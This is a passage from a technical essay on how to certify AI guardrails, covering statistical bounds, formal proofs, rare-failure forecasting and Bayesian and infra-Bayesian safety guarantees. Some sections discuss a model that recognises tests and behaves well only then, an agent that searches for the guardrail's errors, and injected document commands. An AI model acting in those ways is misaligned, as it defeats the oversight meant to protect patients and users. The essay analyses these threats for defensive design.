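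Operators can also bet in the other direction to detect a deterioration. If they tolerate one failure in a million and want an alarm when the rate rises tenfold, they can multiply the money by ten at each failure and reduce it by nine parts in a million at each harmless decision. Two failures within the first 178,000 decisions bring the total above 20 and set off the alarm, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This works well for harms that people can repair, but the alarm requires at least two failures, so it comes too late when the harm is irreversible.

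### Learners that may decline to answer

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced the KWIK framework for learners whose actions affect the data they see. A KWIK learner may answer "I don't know" and then observe the truth, so it can learn without making mistakes. With high probability, all its other answers must be accurate, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be limited.

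A learner might start with 1,024 theories, each of which classifies every action as safe or dangerous. If it answers only when all the remaining theories agree, it never makes a mistake. But it may decline up to 1,023 times, because each answer it is given after declining may refute only one theory, as in the forum discussion of the cautious imitator.

If one mistake is allowed, the learner declines far less often, at most 61 times. It can side with the majority whenever at most 31 of the remaining theories disagree, because if the majority is wrong, no more than 31 theories are left. When the minority is larger, the learner declines, and the answer eliminates at least 32 theories. Much of the need to ask for help therefore comes from allowing no mistakes at all, a requirement that is hard to relax when a single mistake can kill someone.

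Standard KWIK also assumes realizability, as Szita and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. They study a version that relaxes this assumption.

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues study irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Like Cohen and colleagues, they reject learning by trial and error for these, and their agent can ask a mentor instead. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the chances at each step.

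Asking for help isn't enough if each situation is unlike all earlier ones, because the mentor's previous answers are then useless and the agent must either keep asking or risk a mistake. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the mentor's behavior is also simple enough to learn, their agent's rate of questions and its shortfall in safety compared with the mentor both tend to zero as the planned run gets longer. In 2025 they extended this approach to environments where actions have lasting effects.

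In a hospital, the guarantee would depend mainly on the similarity assumption. Two patients' records may be nearly identical except for one allergy, and a similarity measure that gives the allergy too little weight would lead the agent to act when it should ask. An auditor can at least examine such a measure and test it on known cases, but can't do the same for the prior weight of an unknown true theory.

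### Proofs about every input up to a set size

Formal proof is the only method here that doesn't sample cases. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove properties of compiled software. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned the expected results of these tests into mathematical statements and had Claude look for proofs. A small, trusted part of the proof assistant Rocq then checked each proof.

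Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries first, and it found no proof for some other targets.

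These are certificates in the full sense because they cover particular programs with inputs up to a stated finite limit, and anyone with a computer can check the reasoning. They explicitly assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other kinds of bugs.

RISC-V is less common than x86, which most servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. The proof is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the code.

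In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that no problem yet qualified. Some now seem to, at least for properties as easy to define as not crashing. Their deeper objection still holds. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

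For an AI guardrail, the most promising targets for proof are the parts around the neural network. Developers could try to prove that the software never carries out an action before the guardrail has approved it, or that an infusion pump never exceeds a set dose whatever the AI requests. Proving that a prescription won't harm the patient, however, would require a formal description of the patient.

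### Using a limit law as a forecast

Deployments are often far larger than tests, so they can produce failures too rare to appear in an evaluation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A query can be dangerous even if the model refuses it every time in the test, so they estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas.

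The most dangerous queries matter most, so Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. They fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

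To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method extrapolates by assuming that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten, which gives about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict misbehavior even if the model never misbehaved in testing.

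Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against queries they had held back. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

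I think this is a sound use of an asymptotic result, and it matches Geyer's advice to treat limit theory as a heuristic and test it. The theorem suggests the shape of the curve, and held-out data show how well that shape fits at a particular sample size. The forecast still isn't a certificate, because it has no confidence level and some forecasts miss by more than a factor of ten. The experiments also extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000, while companies' models answer billions of queries a day.

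### When the test is unlike the deployment

Every statistical method in this section assumes some stable connection between test cases and those in use. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest building tests from past usage or small trial releases, and updating the forecasts during deployment. These measures help with ordinary drift, but are less useful against an attacker who invents a new technique and applies it thousands of times on the first day.

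A model that can recognize tests breaks the connection between test results and behaviour in use, even if the test cases are realistic in every respect people can think of. Suppose it recognizes 99.9% of them and always behaves well on those. Then only 3,000 of three million harmless trials carry any information about its behaviour in use, and the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below one in a thousand rather than one in a million. Developers can't tell from the test record whether this has happened, so they would have to bound the recognition rate by other means, and a model that hides its misbehaviour might also hide its ability to recognize tests.

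Conformal risk control needs at least 99 examples of a harm before it can guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, even if the guardrail catches all of them. If the harm has never occurred, there are no examples and the formula gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 1), or 100%, so the operator has to choose the most cautious setting and block everything.

Formal proof can cover a harm that nobody has seen, provided someone can define it. The developers of an infusion pump can prove that the pump stays below a fixed limit without a record of overdoses, but they have to know what the limit should be and for which patients a much smaller dose is fatal.

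## What should a useful guarantee for a Bayesian guardrail say?

A Bayesian guardrail could help with harms that have never occurred and that nobody can define exactly, because its theories can link them to past observations. For example, a theory of how the body clears a drug can predict a fatal dose that nobody has given. The operator still needs a guarantee for the whole deployment, and the existing theorems cover only parts of it.

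### From one action to a million

Suppose the guardrail reports a figure g for each proposed action and allows the action only if g is at most c. Let p be the true probability that the action causes harm, now or later, given everything that happened before it. Suppose also that, except with probability δ, p never exceeds g by more than ε during the deployment. Then

P(any harm from T allowed actions) ≤ δ + T(c + ε)

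Harm can happen in two ways. The guardrail's figure may at some point be too low by more than ε, which has probability at most δ. Otherwise, each action the guardrail allowed had a probability of harm of at most c + ε, so the T actions together contribute at most T(c + ε). The actions don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

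For a million actions and a target of 1%, if δ is 0.005, c + ε can be at most 5 in a billion. By the 3/n rule, direct testing would need about 600 million harmless trials to support a failure rate this low with 95% confidence. Reducing the chance of a wrong conclusion to 0.5%, to match δ, would take about 1.06 billion trials.

A hospital guardrail that allows a one-in-10,000 risk per dose would use up the same risk budget in 50 doses. More modest guarantees are much easier to support. For 1,000 actions, a target of 5% and a δ of 1%, c + ε can be as high as 4 in 100,000, and supporting that bound takes about 75,000 harmless trials.

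A fixed threshold leaves most of the budget unused if nearly all actions are far below it. The guardrail can instead keep a running total of g + ε for the actions it allows, and block any action that would take the total above 0.005. The same proof gives the same 1% limit. If ε is one in a billion, a million actions use up 0.001 through ε, which leaves 0.004 for g. That allows 40 actions where g is one in 10,000, provided g is negligible for the rest. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues mention an online risk budget as one option but leave the details to future work.

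The form of the error matters too. If ε is half a percentage point, the error allowed on a single action equals the whole 0.005. A guarantee that the true risk is at most ten times the figure would be far more useful, because the permitted error then shrinks with the figure. A million actions would meet the target if their figures averaged no more than 5 in 10 billion.

T has to count the decisions made by every copy of the system. If 1,000 hospitals make a million decisions each, c + ε must be a thousand times smaller than for one hospital. Retraining affects δ instead. If developers retrain the guardrail every week and each version has its own 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one version fails in a year could reach 26%.

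### Does the operator need to know the true theory's weight?

In the 2025 harm bound, the cautious set needs an α below δ · w, where w is the true theory's unknown prior weight. But the lower bound that Bengio and colleagues proved for the true theory's posterior weight also supports a rule that doesn't require knowing w. The guardrail can keep every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight, and report the highest risk that any of them predicts. The true theory then stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

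This rule doesn't make the guardrail more useful, though. The earlier false theory agrees with the true one except in predicting that aspirin becomes fatal tomorrow. The data so far have changed both theories' weights by the same factor, so the false one stays in the set however complicated it is. If the list contains all computable theories, the guardrail blocks everything. The number of theories that fit the data is a bigger obstacle than not knowing w.

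A shorter list helps most if its theories connect rare harms to common observations. Suppose a rival theory gives every allowed action a one-in-100-million chance of harm and otherwise agrees with a true theory that predicts no harm. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.005, the guardrail would need about 1.2 billion harmless actions to rule out the rival, which is no better than direct testing. If the rival also predicts that the drug stays in the blood twice as long as the true theory predicts, a few dozen blood tests might be enough.

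Developers could also use partial theories, which describe only some aspects of the world. For example, the claim that patients with healthy kidneys clear a drug within a day is much shorter than a complete description of a hospital, and it can be true even if nobody can describe the rest. But Bayes' rule requires a probability for every observation, which a partial theory doesn't supply.

The operator can also choose α from labelled cases. Lowering α can only add theories to the cautious set, so it can only raise the reported risk. The operator can therefore use conformal risk control to choose α, as long as blocking everything is available as a fallback. If the guardrail blocks all of 199 dangerous examples at the chosen setting, the expected chance of missing the next dangerous action is at most 0.5%. If at most one proposed action in a million is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous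 approvals in a million proposals is at most 0.005, which fits the budget.

That calculation replaces the unknown w with two assumptions that an auditor can at least test: new dangerous actions resemble the 199 examples, and the agent proposes them very rarely. An agent that looks for the guardrail's mistakes can violate both assumptions.

### Measuring the distance to the exact posterior

Part of ε comes from inference error, the distance between the computed posterior and the exact one. Statisticians can measure this distance in some cases, but their measurements are far too coarse when the allowed error is a few billionths.

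Bidirectional Monte Carlo needs an exact draw from the posterior, which is usually unavailable for real data but easy to get for simulated data. The tester draws a theory from the prior and generates data from it. Given those data, the theory is an exact draw from the posterior. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) use this method in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* to test samplers that move gradually from the prior to the posterior.

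On average, running such a sampler forwards underestimates the data's log probability, and running it backwards from the exact draw overestimates it. The average gap between the two estimates is an upper bound on the relative entropy between the sampler's output and the exact posterior, summed over both directions. In small examples where Grosse and colleagues could calculate the true value, this bound was often close to it.

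The gap closes only in the limit of unlimited computation, but an operator can estimate it after any number of steps, unlike the unknown N in the i.i.d. harm bound. This makes the method a good model for a certificate, even though its numbers are not yet good enough for rare harms. If the gap is 0.001 nats and the guardrail reports a risk of one in a billion, the risk under the exact posterior could still be about one in 11,000. To guarantee that this risk is at most 5 in a billion, the gap would have to be below about 6 billionths of a nat.

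The limit is also rigorous only for simulated data. Grosse and colleagues therefore propose fitting the model's general settings to the real data, simulating new data with those settings, and checking that the sampler behaves similarly on both. This is a sensible check for typical cases. But a theory with a prior weight of one in a billion will hardly ever generate the simulated data, so testers would probably miss a failure that occurs only under that theory.

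Simulation-based calibration uses the same kind of simulated data. For each dataset, the tester takes some quantity, such as a drug's toxicity, and ranks its true value among the values that the inference method draws. If the method is exact, every rank is equally likely. With 1,000 simulated datasets, about 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of the range, give or take 9 or 10. A test of this size can reveal errors of a few percentage points, but not of a few billionths. A method that ignores the data and draws from the prior can also pass, because it too produces every rank equally often.

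Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simpler family. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) derive rigorous limits on the resulting errors in posterior means and uncertainties. They compute these limits from the method's standard outputs and simple simulations, without an exact posterior draw. But a mean and standard deviation only loosely limit the probability of rare events. If a drug causes harm above a certain concentration and we know only the mean and standard deviation, that concentration would have to be about 14,000 standard deviations above the mean to guarantee a risk below 5 in a billion.

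For very rare harms, a small model with an exact posterior may therefore be better than a large approximate one. Context tree weighting and the game with 1,024 theories have no inference error apart from rounding. A neural network could still convert a patient's record into the model's inputs, but the developers would need a separate bound on the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an estimator of the Predictor's error so that the guardrail could be stricter where the error is likely to be large, but the estimator would also need a guarantee.

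### When no complete theory is true

A guardrail is especially likely to lack the true theory because it has to predict agents that may be at least as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for two players who each assume that the other's strategy is on a given list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so if both players do well, at least one may face an opponent they never considered.

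Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, allows theories to be incomplete. An ordinary theory gives one probability distribution for the results of each action, but an infra-Bayesian theory can give a set of distributions. Nature may choose any member of the set at each step, even in response to what the agent did earlier. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result within the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the theory only sets limits on what people might do.

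This could help with the earlier hospital example, where the data increasingly favoured a theory that missed a rare drug interaction. A partial theory could make the same predictions for ordinary patients but allow any risk from 0% to 100% for patients exposed to the interaction. Such a theory is incomplete but true, and a guardrail that assumes the worst risk it allows would block the drug for those patients.

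Appel and Kosoy replace Bayes' rule with an imaginary prediction market in which each partial theory is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds were too often outside the range that a true theory allows, that theory's bettor would end up with more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,024 theories and δ = 0.005, the total error, measured by squared Hellinger distance, is at most 12.9.

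Like Solomonoff's bound, this one limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose a dose's risk of poisoning is 1% or more under a true theory but one in 10,000 by the market's estimate. Each such dose adds 0.004 to the total, so the bound allows about 3,200 of them, which would poison around 32 patients.

A more cautious guardrail could test each partial theory with imaginary bets that don't make money on average under any distribution the theory allows, and drop the theory if the starting money ever grows 200-fold. By Ville's inequality, it would drop a given true theory with probability at most 0.5%. It would then report the highest risk that any remaining theory allows.

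However, "anything can happen" is also a true partial theory, and a guardrail with this theory on its list would block every action. Developers therefore have to leave it out and assume that at least one of the more informative theories is true. This is still much weaker than assuming a complete and exact description of the world, and experts could examine each partial theory separately.

Most results on robust learning concern regret, here the reward an agent loses compared with the best that a true partial theory guarantees. For learning in episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

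H · √(S³AT)

with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes. Take 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and a total reward of about 1 per episode. Ignoring the missing factors, the bound says nothing until about a billion episodes have passed, and it takes ten trillion to bring the average loss down to 1%. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time one can achieve √T regret.

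Kosoy and Pathak found a simpler problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The actions and outcomes are points in balls, and each theory is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps track of which outcomes seem possible and chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. It repeats that action until the average result falls clearly outside the expected region, then enlarges the region. It does this only about log T times in T steps. Its regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. An earlier version had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement. Over a million steps, it reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

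Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient general solution. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability assignments to a finite list of outcomes. A guardrail that has to distinguish between recovery, injury and death would naturally need a simplex.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small decision problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change. In a test where the agent could not assign meaningful probabilities to everything, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

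A learner with low regret can still be unsafe. If each harm reduces reward by one unit, regret of order √T over T decisions allows on the order of 1,000 extra harms in a million decisions. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is also optimistic, so it may try a dangerous action because that action could still turn out to be the best.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads permanently to heaven and the alternative leads permanently to hell. In the other, the effects are reversed. No policy has low regret in both environments, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good answer to such traps. Partial theories could be valuable for a guardrail, but the guardrail should combine them with pessimism about risk.

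### An agent that searches for mistakes

Average accuracy is measured on queries from a fixed source, but an agent can choose its own queries. If the guardrail makes a dangerous error on one query in a million, an agent that searches a million independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding such an error, the same chance as the attacker who tried 10,000 rewordings.

Picking one of k candidates makes any particular query at most k times as likely as before. If the average error rate is η before the search, it is therefore at most kη afterward. An agent that searches a million candidates for each of a million actions would need an η of at most 5 in 10^15 to stay within the budget. Supporting this by direct testing would take about 600 trillion harmless trials. Learning theorists make a similar assumption when they study smoothed adversaries, which, as Kosoy and Pathak explain, can raise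 the probability of an outcome only by a limited factor.

An operator could limit k by allowing only ten proposals per action, which relaxes the requirement on η to 5 in 10 billion. But this fails if the agent can search without making proposals, for example by training its own imitation of the guardrail or learning from other agents' attempts.

The 2025 harm bound holds however much the agent searches, as long as the cautious set is computed exactly and contains the true theory. If a network approximates the set, the agent can look for actions where the network leaves out the theory that predicts harm. A useful bound on ε must therefore hold for every action the agent could propose, or come with a limit on the search.

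Scientist AI's design may prevent attacks that insert commands into documents. According to Bengio and colleagues, if a document contains a command to ignore the system's instructions, the training data format represents it only as something that someone wrote. The Predictor therefore has no reason to obey it. This defence is plausible, but it sets no limit on the errors that a search could find.

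### Limiting refusals

A guardrail that blocked everything would satisfy the harm guarantee, so the operator needs a second guarantee that limits how often the guardrail refuses safe actions. For example, it might refuse at most 5% of the prescriptions that experienced doctors would approve. This guarantee is much easier to test because such prescriptions are common. If the guardrail refuses 200 out of 10,000 of these, its refusal rate on similar prescriptions is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence.

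Both guarantees must hold for the same settings. In the game with 1,024 theories, the settings that satisfied the harm theorem often ended the episode before the agent could act. A developer who reported the safety of a strict setting and the refusal rate of a lax one would mislead readers.

Refusals can also cause harm. The 2026 argument measures risk relative to withholding an answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes withholding is the conservative choice. In a hospital, the operator could have the guardrail call a doctor whenever it refuses a prescription. If it refused 2% of a million prescriptions, it would make 20,000 calls. The guarantee should include the harm from delays and from the doctors' mistakes.

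### A specification for the whole guarantee

A complete guarantee might state that, over the next million actions, the probability that an allowed action causes a specified harm is at most 1%, even if the agent chooses each action from up to ten candidates. It would also state that the guardrail refuses at most 5% of routine actions and passes the refused ones to a doctor. Finally, it would give the guardrail's version, the guarantee's expiry date, and the premises an auditor has checked.

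The 2026 safety theorem needs some translation before we can compare it with this. Its limit on the probability of a dangerous Predictor, C_bad · R_shell, plays the role of δ. Any other Predictor raises the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by at most A_safe. If b is the probability of harm when the system withholds every answer, then

P(harm) ≤ C_bad · R_shell + b · e^(A_safe)

If b is one in a million and the designers accept a tenfold increase in the odds, the second term is one in 100,000. This term is not multiplied by T because A_safe already covers the whole deployment. However, b and the increase in odds are both relative to the posterior.

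| What must the guarantee state? | 2025 harm bound | 2026 safety theorem | Robust regret bounds of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | Any yes-or-no event that the data provide information about | Any event the designers specify, but the case for small constants requires many coordinated errors | Only low reward |
| The period | All times, one action at a time | A whole deployment of one Predictor | A chosen number of rounds |
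| The total probability of harm | δ + Tc | C_bad · R_shell + b · e^(A_safe), with both constants unknown | None |
| The effect of a search by the agent | None if the cautious set is exact | Not covered for adversarial queries | Not covered for a guardrail |
| The inference error | Assumed to be zero | Allowed, but without a measured limit | Under control in one efficient special case |
| What happens if no complete theory is true | The proof fails | Safety is only relative to the posterior | One true partial theory is enough |
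| The rate of refusals | No limit | No limit | A limit on lost reward |

For a small, well-understood problem, an operator could fill most of the gaps in the 2025 column. A computer can calculate the posterior exactly for a short list of theories, the guardrail can keep a running total of risk, and testers can measure refusals. The auditor would still have to accept the assumption that one of the theories is true, which partial theories could make easier to defend. The form of the 2026 theorem is better suited to a long deployment, but the operator would first need numerical limits on R_shell and C_bad, and evidence that the posterior itself predicts the harm.
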